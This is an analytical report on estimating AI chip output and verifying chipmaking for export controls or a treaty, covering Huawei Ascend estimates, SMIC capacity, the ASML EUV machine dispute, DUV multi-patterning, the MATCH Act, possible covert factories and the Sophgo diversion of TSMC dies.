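Where it can, Epoch AI estimates wafer output from revenue instead of capacity figures. TSMC publishes its revenue from each manufacturing process, and in the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. Epoch AI divides this by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer to get about 400,000 wafers, then scales up to about 445,000 for the world because TSMC has roughly 90% of the market. The price is uncertain, and Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000 puts TSMC's total between about 364,000 and 471,000 wafers.

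SemiAnalysis publishes its own count of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers. Epoch AI's figures are higher in every quarter of 2025, though only by 4% to 13%, which suggests that the price Epoch assumes is slightly too low.

Epoch AI then estimates how many of the wafers went into AI chips. It divides each designer's revenue by estimated prices to get a number of chips, and converts the chips into wafers:

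Logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Packaging yield is in the formula because a failed package wastes the die inside it. The formulas for packaging and memory work much the same way.

Chips that a company has made but not yet sold have to be estimated separately. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of this to AI chips and divides that amount by the estimated cost of one chip to estimate the number of chips. It also assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips had reached packaging. None of these assumptions can be checked directly against Nvidia's accounts.

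One test of Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip came after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. At that estimated cost, the write-off equals 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, the same range as in independent reports. Epoch AI's packaging totals also agree fairly well with JP Morgan's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with JP Morgan's 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, at 81,000 wafers compared with JP Morgan's 96,000, though the bank's figure may include chips for other companies.

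To calculate its error ranges, Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of values and has a computer run the model 10,000 times with different combinations. It reports the interval that contains the middle 90% of the results. The width varies a great deal:

- For memory's 63% share of AI chip component costs in late 2025, Digital Today reports a range of 60 to 67% if only the memory cost is uncertain, and 54 to 73% if all the component costs are.
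- For Google's AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, the estimate is 441,000, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000.
- For one of the two Google models in that total, the TPU v6e, the estimate is 131,000 and the range is 29,000 to 229,000, nearly a factor of eight.

Annual totals are more reliable than quarterly ones, as Epoch AI advises, because a timing error only moves chips from one quarter to the next. The ranges also leave out errors in the model's design. Epoch AI first estimated that AI chips made up about 12% of advanced logic in 2025, assuming that a wafer is made 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The later methodology uses 10 weeks, along with other changes, and gives about 10%.

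Epoch AI subtracts what the four American designers used from the estimated world supply and labels the rest "Other". This share was 36% of all high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, and fell to 15% in the next quarter. The timing fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US restrictions took effect in December 2024. Analysts can therefore use company accounts to detect that a large amount of memory went somewhere unusual, but not to identify the buyer. A smaller diversion would be indistinguishable from unused capacity, ordinary purchases and errors in the model.

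### Estimates of Huawei's output

SMIC's accounts are much less useful than TSMC's. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) gives SMIC's revenue by application for the second quarter of 2026: 44% from consumer electronics, 17% from smartphones, 17% from industrial and automotive customers, 16% from computers and tablets, and 7% from connected and wearable devices. AI chips have no separate category. Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that 90.8% of revenue in the latest results came from China. Neither breakdown shows how much SMIC earned from 7-nanometre wafers, so analysts can't divide that revenue by a wafer price to estimate how many it made, as they do for TSMC.

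Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei can make differ widely. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), put the number at 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make about 600,000 of its 910C model in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to a summary in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That implies about 300,000 of the 910C in 2025, which falls between the other two estimates.

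| Estimate of Ascend production | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | none given |
| Bloomberg's sources, via IEEE ComSoc | about 300,000 (910C only) | about 600,000 (910C only) |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 without foreign memory |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 is weaker support for Patel and colleagues than it looks, because Epoch AI takes some of its main inputs from SemiAnalysis and both rely on the same figure for China's stock of foreign memory.

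### Why the 2025 estimates differ

Kessler may have been counting something different. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". The higher estimates are for chips that Huawei actually produced or shipped, including many with dies that TSMC made and Huawei obtained through intermediaries. If the Commerce Department counted only what Chinese factories could make from scratch, stockpiled dies would explain much of the gap.

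They would not explain all of it. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC alone would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million of the older 910Bs. They thought a lack of memory kept Huawei from finishing more than 805,000 chips. The remaining disagreement must therefore be about SMIC's yield or how many of its wafers went to Huawei.

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these numbers conservative, and the estimate excludes factories that Huawei is building for itself. Huawei's 910C chip has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and about 80 such dies fit on a wafer. If SMIC's defect rate matches the one in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, about 18% of those dies work, or 14 per wafer.

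At that yield, making 200,000 of the 910C would take about 2,400 wafers a month, or 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Making a million would take about 12,000 a month, or 26%. Either share is plausible, because SMIC also makes phone chips on the same lines and, according to Patel and colleagues, earns more from them. An estimate of Huawei's output could therefore be wrong by a factor of five even if SMIC's advanced capacity were known exactly.

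The same arithmetic helps check the sources. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. But 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die works. The claim would make sense if it meant millions of dies a year.

It is also easy to confuse dies with chips. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026. At two dies per chip, that would make up to 800,000 chips, while Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips would require about 3 million dies.

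### Why the 2026 estimates differ

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory around the end of 2025. ChangXin Memory (CXMT), China's main producer of high-bandwidth memory, would then supply about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's total is at least five times larger, but it consists of four groups of chips with different sources of memory:

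- 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower memory similar to that in phones
- 430,000 of the 910C, with memory from the foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 of the Ascend 950DT, with high-bandwidth memory from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese producer
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with memory smuggled in 2026

The two estimates nearly agree on the number of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, at 240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000. Almost all of the overall gap comes from the foreign memory that Huawei still had or could get, and from its decision to design a chip that needs no high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for the first stage of running a model, when the model processes the user's prompt, because slow memory does less harm there. The total counts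 the 950PR as a full chip even though it can't do everything that a 950DT can.

Epoch AI is confident about some of these numbers but describes its smuggling estimate as highly speculative. For Chinese memory, it assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year, and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese high-bandwidth memory by a factor of four. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that Huawei's Ascend processors take about eight months from the start of a wafer to packaging, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Much of the capacity that SMIC adds in the second half of 2026 will therefore not produce Ascends until 2027.

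Huawei also needs enough wafers from SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity is a more immediate constraint on China's effort to replace Nvidia than the country's ability to design chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and needs wafers from the same lines. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), but a shortage of parts other than wafers would have had the same effect.

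A rough calculation suggests that memory limits Huawei more than wafers do. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, much smaller than the 910C's, probably because Huawei wanted a better yield from SMIC. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer, and about 35% of them work at the defect rate used above. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would then need roughly 9,000 wafers a month before packaging losses, or 15% of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. Even with half the yield, Huawei would need less than a third of SMIC's advanced capacity. Wafers would be Huawei's main constraint only if SMIC had far less 7-nanometre capacity than forecast, had much worse yields, or sold most of its wafers to other customers. The shortage Liang and Li describe could easily be real for smaller designers, who have to compete for the wafers that Huawei and the phone makers leave.

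The range of estimates matters less for comparing China with the United States. Because the Ascends are slower, Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million into 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and only 6% at the extremes of the error ranges. Epoch AI's estimate does not contradict the much lower figure that Feith gave the Senate, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. Epoch AI rates the B300 at 6.75 times the speed of an Ascend 950 for low-precision arithmetic, so its 1.07 million Ascend 950s would equal about 160,000 B300s, before counting the 910Cs. Estimates this rough are good enough for export controls but not for a treaty cap, because the difference between 300,000 Ascends and 1.5 million would be far larger than any cheating the cap was meant to catch.

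### What data would narrow the range

SMIC could remove some of the uncertainty by publishing its revenue for each process, as TSMC does. But analysts would still need to know how many of the 7-nanometre wafers go to Huawei and how many dies on each wafer work. Inspectors would have to get those figures from the records of SMIC and its customers.

Outsiders can learn more by examining the chips themselves. Analysts who took an Ascend 910C apart found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, but one teardown is weak evidence about the whole supply. If researchers could buy a few hundred Ascend chips made in different months, they could estimate what share contained foreign parts and when the stockpile of each part began to run out. That would show how much of its output Huawei could sustain from Chinese factories, which is the main point in dispute between the 2025 estimates.

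For memory, the most useful numbers would be CXMT's monthly production of high-bandwidth memory and the share of stacks that work. Monthly figures would replace the timing assumptions that change Epoch AI's result by a factor of four.

However, counting high-bandwidth memory is no longer enough to work out how many Ascend chips are made. Half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, or 750,000 chips, have none, and the memory they probably use instead is too common to be a useful basis for a count. Packaging is a better place to count, because every Ascend has to be packaged, whatever memory it uses and wherever its dies came from.

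## Whether chipmaking machines and hidden factories can be found

Counting chips at packaging or any other stage gives a true total only if inspectors know about every factory. Treaty designers expect that they would, because a factory for leading AI chips is large and depends on machines from a few suppliers. That reasoning is strong for EUV machines, of which ASML has made only 340, but much weaker for the older DUV machines, since China already has hundreds and SMIC uses them to make AI chips for Huawei. The Chinese factories that have caused the most trouble for export controls were never physically hidden, but outsiders lacked reliable information about who controlled them or what they made.

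### The dispute over a missing EUV machine

EUV machines should be easier to track than almost any other industrial product. Each is roughly the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, as ASML pointed out in Gore-Langton (2026), *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. Sales to China have been blocked since 2019.

In meetings in spring 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, nevertheless told ASML's leaders that Washington was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. Bloomberg made the dispute public on 19 June. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML had prepared a document for officials in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), ASML counted 314 machines in use and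 26 decommissioned machines, none of them in China. ASML also said that it automatically detects when a machine stops, behaves abnormally or loses its connection, and that customers cannot move one without its help.

Speaking anonymously, the American officials accused ASML of sending China specialised transport equipment and other components related to EUV, a narrower allegation than the headlines suggested. They did not say they had proof that a whole machine was operating there, and they declined to show documents because the information was sensitive. ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any part "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Both sides could be right, because EUV and DUV machines probably share some ordinary parts, which ASML's denial would not cover.

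The Dutch government seems to have been unconvinced by the allegation. The foreign ministry (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken) described the Bloomberg article as sharing rumours in an internal note, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told The Economist on 2 July that his government was not investigating but would if there were something to investigate. The magazine's article, *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, also quotes people briefed on the claim, who called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts told the magazine that a complete machine was highly unlikely to have reached China, though some thought that components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. The US government had published no evidence by the end of July.

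ASML's account is fairly convincing for the 314 machines in use, because a thief would have to disconnect one in a customer's factory, dismantle it and fly it away without ASML noticing. It is less convincing for the 26 decommissioned machines, because ASML cannot detect a lost connection to a machine that is already switched off. For those, it presumably relies on its own records of where the machines and their parts went. The whole account also comes from ASML itself. An independent check would be inexpensive by the standards of arms control, since inspectors would have only 340 machines to find, compared with about 20 million leading AI chips.

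### What one EUV machine would be worth

Even if China did have an EUV machine, its engineers would find it very hard to copy or to use for making chips, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. A machine contains about 100,000 components, or roughly 700,000 counting the parts inside them, from about 5,000 suppliers. A laser hits droplets of tin some 50,000 times a second to produce the EUV light, and the heat and vibration from each part must not disturb the others. It took decades of testing and repair to learn how to make all this work, and much of that knowledge was never written down, so taking a machine apart would reveal only some of it.

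A working machine also needs a supply chain around it. Gilli and colleagues list several inputs that come from very few companies:

- a handful of mainly Japanese firms make the light-sensitive chemicals, called photoresists, that are good enough for volume production with EUV
- Tokyo Electron sells essentially all the machines that apply and develop those chemicals
- two or three companies make the blank plates for EUV photomasks
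- Lasertec has a near-monopoly on the machines that inspect the masks with EUV light

ASML also keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' factories, and each trains for nearly a year before working alone. One of them reportedly prevented a breakdown by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose.

A rough calculation shows how much this support matters. Suppose a machine prints 150 wafers an hour and each wafer needs 14 layers printed with EUV, which is about right for a 5-nanometre process. A wafer holds 63 dies of the H100's size, as before. The running times and yields below are guesses:

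| | With full support | Without ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time the machine runs | 70% | 10% |
| Wafers completed in a year | 66,000 | 9,400 |
| Yield | 50% | 10% |
| Working dies in a year | 2.1 million | 59,000 |

A single missing machine with full support could therefore undo a large part of the export controls, if the factory had everything else it needed. An unsupported machine's output would be small compared with the millions of chips that American companies buy, but it could still be a serious breach of a treaty that limited unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents.

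Gilli and colleagues mainly ask whether China could run or reproduce the machine at a competitive speed and cost. A government that wanted only a few thousand chips for a secret project could accept far worse results. But an isolated machine is so unproductive because it depends on a supply chain, and that dependence should also make it easier to find. It would need photoresist, mask blanks and spare parts that very few companies sell, and those companies could report unusual orders.

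### China's own EUV prototype

ASML's records cannot cover a machine that somebody else builds. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Semafor's summary, *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. ASML said it could not control where former employees worked, though they were bound by confidentiality agreements.

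The prototype had not made a working chip when Reuters wrote about it. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, but most of the industry experts cited by The Economist in July 2026 thought that unrealistic, and some thought a fully functional machine could take a decade. They also accepted that China was progressing faster than they had expected. Chinese media made a bolder claim in March 2025, that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source ever confirmed it, according to Tom's Hardware.

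Chinese researchers are also working on ways to produce EUV light without ASML's tin droplets. One idea from Tsinghua University would use a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference, which would be hard to conceal. Tom's Hardware calls it an academic project, while Gilli and colleagues report that it is moving from laboratory demonstrations to a dedicated facility.

The prototype is more worrying for tracking than for chip supply, since it will probably add nothing to China's output for several years. The public learned of it only about nine months or more after it was completed, even though Western governments had the strongest reasons to look for this kind of machine. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier. If it becomes a production machine, China could have EUV capacity for which no foreign company has delivery records, service logs or a remote connection.

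### How DUV machines print 7-nanometre chips

SMIC does not need EUV to make AI chips. The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens:

Smallest distance between repeating lines = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Engineers call this immersion DUV. Its lines can repeat every 71 nanometres at best, and in practice every 80 or so. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and at a numerical aperture of 0.33 the theoretical limit is about 20 nanometres. The densest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip repeats roughly every 40 nanometres, so a factory with only DUV has to build up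 the pattern in stages, a technique called multi-patterning. The simplest version works like this:

1. Engineers divide the lines for one layer between two photomasks. Each mask has every second line, so its lines are 80 nanometres apart and DUV can print them.
2. The factory prints the first mask and etches those lines into a hard film on the wafer.
3. It coats the wafer again and prints the second mask, shifted by 40 nanometres so that the new lines fall midway between the old ones.
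4. It etches the second set of lines and then transfers the combined pattern into the material below.

If the second exposure is a few nanometres out of place, some lines will be too close together and the die may fail. Another version avoids this problem by printing only one set of lines. The factory deposits a thin film on the sides of each line and removes the line, leaving two thinner lines in its place. Repeating the process gives four. The factory also needs further exposures to cut the lines where the circuit has gaps, and many more rounds of depositing and etching.

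These extra steps reduce the yield. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers, each of which needs one exposure with EUV but three with DUV. Using DUV then adds 20 exposures. If every extra exposure ruins 1% of the dies, the factory loses 18% of them. If it ruins 3%, the factory loses 46%. The extra exposures also take machine time, so the same machines finish fewer wafers.

The method is well understood, and TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV alone. Sources disagree about how much further it can go. Gilli and colleagues call it inefficient, hard to scale and progressively less competitive for the most critical layers at 5 nanometres and below. The Economist reports that Chinese companies have already used it to go below 7 nanometres, and that some American experts think it could give China millions of advanced chips. These positions are compatible, because Huawei cannot buy from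 TSMC and will use an uncompetitive method with a poor yield if the alternative is having no chips.

Multi-patterning makes factories harder to monitor because it allows the same immersion DUV machine to print both car chips and AI processors. Finding an EUV machine in China is enough to establish a violation, but an inspector who finds an immersion DUV machine still has to work out which chips it is making.

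### How machines, parts and servicing get through

Outsiders do not have a good public count of China's DUV machines. ASML's China manager said in 2023 that the company had about 1,400 DUV lithography and metrology (measuring) machines there, but did not say how many were of each kind. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* first reported that the total would reach 600, then corrected this as a mistranslation of another of the manager's remarks. ASML surely knows the real number, so the public count is poor partly because the company has not disclosed it.

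Most of the machines arrived legally. Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of foreign equipment in 2024, including lithography machines. DUV-related exports to China brought in about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to The Economist. The Netherlands has restricted some of the better machines since September 2023, and late that year it partly revoked a licence covering two models. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee, warned that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, Bloomberg Government reported in *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

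Restricted chipmakers can also get machines through unlisted companies. The select committee drew attention to sales to SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu, three Chinese companies it linked to Huawei's network. The United States added all three to the Entity List only in December 2024, after they had bought foreign machines. Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that controls covering all of China would end this kind of evasion "at the source". This is mostly right for complete lithography machines, since customs officers can more easily establish that a 100-tonne machine is going to China than discover who is behind the buyer. The argument is less convincing for components, which are small, have other uses and can be sent through a third country by a trader.

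Parts and servicing matter almost as much as new machines. Lithography machines need spare parts, software and regular adjustment, so China's existing machines would become less productive if foreign suppliers stopped supporting them. It is unclear how quickly this would happen, because Chinese engineers have had years to learn how to maintain DUV machines and could strip some machines for parts. A ban on servicing would also make the machines harder to track, because foreign engineers who repair a machine can see where it is and roughly how heavily it is being used. Their employers may not share this information with any government, but after a complete ban they would no longer have it.

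Enforcement against toolmakers has been slow. In the clearest case, the American supplier Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million to settle BIS's charges over shipments to SMIC. BIS alleged that the company had sent ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, through its South Korean subsidiary without the required licences. The shipments began after BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, so the penalty came years too late to affect what SMIC could make with the machines. Applied Materials knew where the machines had gone, so better tracking technology would have done little to prevent this failure of licensing.

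Witnesses at a House hearing in November 2025 blamed the remaining gaps on weak controls by allies, weak enforcement and staff shortages at BIS, according to Medill on the Hill's *House Committee Warns Export Control Loopholes Are Accelerating China's Chipmaking* (2025). ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the United States had not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024.

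### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close several of these gaps. It would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to China and restrict servicing, spare parts and software for those already there. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the United States could apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies, and ASML would risk heavy penalties if it kept selling to China.

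The Foundation for American Innovation describes the bill's controls as country-wide, while Tom's Hardware describes the original bill as a ban on sales to five chipmakers (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC). The difference matters because a law that named only those five would still let an unlisted affiliate buy for them.

The Netherlands has lobbied hard against the bill. Sjoerdsma objects to American law applying to Dutch companies and thinks each country should judge its own security risks. His government also says American policy is contradictory, because Washington wants to stop sales of older DUV machines while allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip that can only be made with EUV. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue, or around €9 billion, to come from China, according to a report carried by Euronext. China has introduced regulations that let it punish foreign companies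 for complying with American export controls, so ASML could face penalties from either government for obeying the other.

The MATCH Act came close to passing in December 2026. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad and thought it might slip to the next year. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the negotiated text of the annual defence bill came out the same day and included the act. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). On 9 December the defence bill still needed final votes in both chambers.

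Even if the MATCH Act passes, it would slow the growth of China's capacity more than it would reveal what that capacity is. It would not remove the machines that Chinese factories already have, and it would give Chinese chipmakers another reason to buy from domestic toolmakers. Those toolmakers are still far behind. Gilli and colleagues count five Chinese immersion machines due for delivery in 2026, while ASML shipped 131 comparable machines in 2025.

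### Factories with a hidden owner or purpose

The known cases of secret chip factories in China involve hidden ownership rather than hidden buildings. In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned its members that Huawei was building a network of factories under other companies' names. It said that Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more, with about $30 billion in state support. Huawei used other names to buy American equipment that it could not buy under its own.

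Anyone could see these buildings, and foreign suppliers delivered machines to some of them, but the suppliers and licensing officials lacked proof that Huawei was behind the factories. Satellite pictures do little to show that, so investigators need company registers, funding records, job advertisements and evidence of where the engineers used to work. Such evidence takes time to collect, and about 16 months passed between the association's warning and the listing of SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu.

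In October 2024, SemiAnalysis described a case in which a factory's purpose was hidden. A bridge that could carry wafers connected two neighbouring SMIC buildings. American rules treated one as an advanced factory and restricted its purchases, while the other could buy equipment as a maker of older chips. If wafers can travel between the buildings, a machine delivered to the unrestricted one can help make a restricted chip. The allegation that SMIC has labelled advanced plants as 28-nanometre sites raises the same problem within a single plant.

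These cases are harder for export controls than they would be for a treaty. An American official deciding whether to license a sale has to rely on what the buyer says and what investigators can find out from abroad. A treaty inspector could walk across the bridge and check. The inspector also would not need to establish whether Huawei secretly owned a factory, because the treaty would cover the factory's output whoever owned it.

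### Whether a covert factory is possible

Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today, and the argument for that is strong. Such a factory needs hundreds of specialised machines, a very clean and stable building, a large electricity supply, ultrapure water and regular deliveries of chemicals. It also needs experienced engineers, and somebody might notice that they had left their old employers. Making the most advanced chips also requires ASML's EUV machines.

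But that argument depends on the government wanting leading AI chips. One that wanted to break a treaty might settle for older chips, and for far fewer of them than a commercial factory makes. For example, a secret project might need the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and use chips like Huawei's 910C. If each chip is worth about 0.6 of an H100, the project would need around 170,000 chips. At the defect rate used earlier, a wafer gives 14 working dies, enough for seven chips, so the project would need about 24,000 wafers, or 2,000 a month for a year.

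Commercial factories usually process tens of thousands of wafers a month. One immersion machine might be enough for a hidden factory's most difficult printing. If it exposes 200 wafers an hour, runs 60% of the time and has to expose each wafer 40 times, it can finish about 2,200 wafers a month. The factory would also need memory, packaging and many other machines for etching, depositing, measuring and less demanding lithography, and in practice its operators would want a spare immersion machine. But China has hundreds of immersion machines, and nobody outside the country could easily tell if one or two had moved.

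If better algorithms cut the computing power the project needed to a tenth, 200 wafers a month would be enough. That is closer to the output of a research line than of a factory, and universities and companies run research lines openly. The claim that no covert factory can exist will therefore probably become less true over time, even if chipmaking gets no easier. Each improvement in Chinese-made equipment would weaken it further, because a factory that bought only Chinese machines would leave no sales records with foreign suppliers.

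Instead of building a secret factory, a government might make the chips in a known one and misreport the yield. That would be much cheaper, and fewer people would need to know about it. Two thousand wafers a month is only about 4% of the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC could start on its advanced lines at the end of 2025. For at least the next few years, the accuracy of inspections at known factories is therefore a bigger concern than an undiscovered factory.

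### What would settle the question

The EUV dispute is the easiest to resolve. Washington could show its evidence to the Dutch government in confidence, and inspectors from both countries could check ASML's list against the machines. They should start with the 26 decommissioned machines, tracing the mirrors, light sources and other major parts as well as the frames. If all of those are accounted for, only the allegation about components remains, and the inspectors could check that against shipping records.

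For DUV, the most useful evidence would be a list of every immersion machine in China by site, compiled from the records of ASML and its Japanese competitor Nikon. Service visits and orders for spare parts would show which machines were running. Multi-patterning should also show up in a factory's purchases, since it takes many more etching and deposition machines for each wafer than a 28-nanometre process does. A supposed 28-nanometre plant with the equipment of a 7-nanometre one would deserve a closer look. The suppliers already have most of this information, but they haven't combined it, and a servicing ban would gradually make it outdated.

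It is harder to test whether outsiders could find a small covert factory, because any they missed would not appear in the evidence. Governments could run a trial on friendly territory by choosing an existing research line that processes a few hundred wafers a month and asking analysts to find it using satellite pictures, electricity data and equipment sales for the whole country. If the analysts failed to find a line that nobody was trying to hide, treaty designers would have to stop assuming that every factory can be known, or set their limits high enough that a factory of that size would not matter.

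## How dies, memory and packaging escape control between factories

The largest known leak of AI chip parts began at TSMC, which has well-known factories and keeps detailed records. In 2023 and 2024 Huawei obtained two to three million processor dies from TSMC through a front company that hid who the real buyer was, although the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Over roughly the same period, Chinese buyers stockpiled enough foreign high-bandwidth memory to turn nearly all of those dies into AI chips, and most of that trade was probably legal. Both the dies and the memory left known hands before they became finished chips, whereas proposals to track chips from the factory assume that parts stay in known hands until then.

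### The Sophgo case

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo was not on the Entity List, so TSMC could make advanced chips for it as long as they stayed below the American thresholds for AI chips. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million of wafers as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

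TSMC knew little about the finished chip beyond what Sophgo told it, including how powerful the chip would be. A foundry prints the layout it receives, and the die leaves the factory before anyone attaches memory or a second die. The die's size, however, was one good reason for suspicion. At about 665 square millimetres, it was not far below the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece (around 850), and few products other than AI processors need a die that big.

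The scheme came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC then informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo, whose order reportedly matched the die. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*). *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that the US government, TechInsights and others had by then acquired several 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies.

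There are two main counts of the dies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million, while Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million. The committee's letter says "millions" but cites Patel and colleagues, so it does not confirm their figure independently. Huawei's 910B uses one die and its 910C uses two. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, which gives these totals if Huawei had used all the dies for 910Cs:

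| | CSIS's officials | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | 2 million | 2.9 million |
| Ascend 910Cs at two dies each | 1 million | 1.45 million |
| 910Cs that survive packaging | 750,000 | 1.1 million |

In practice, Huawei used some of the dies for 910Bs. Patel and colleagues estimate that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, but this assumes no dies were lost in packaging.

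The price of the wafers gives a rough check on both die counts. TSMC keeps its prices private, but if it charged about $10,000 for a 7-nanometre wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. At 80 dies per wafer, that is 4 million dies, of which 50% would have to work to reach 2 million and 73% to reach 2.9 million. CSIS estimates that about 41.5% of the dies for Nvidia's first chips on this TSMC process, in 2020, were free of defects. Those dies measured 826 square millimetres, and the same defect rate would give about 49% for Huawei's smaller die. TSMC had probably reduced its defects by 2023, so 2 million looks cautious. The higher count is plausible if the process had improved a lot or Huawei accepted dies with minor faults.

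Either number was large compared with what China could make. In early 2025 SMIC was getting about 16 fully working Ascend dies from each wafer and processing 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, according to CSIS. At that rate, it would have needed its entire 7-nanometre output for nine months to make 2.9 million dies.

The consequences for TSMC have been slow to arrive. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in April 2025 that TSMC was being fined $1 billion, but in August 2026 the House Select Committee on China still described this as a potential penalty. TSMC has cut ties with other customers over similar concerns. A 2026 report by the committee also mentions continuing disputes over how to classify other Chinese chips, such as the S60, designed by Enflame.

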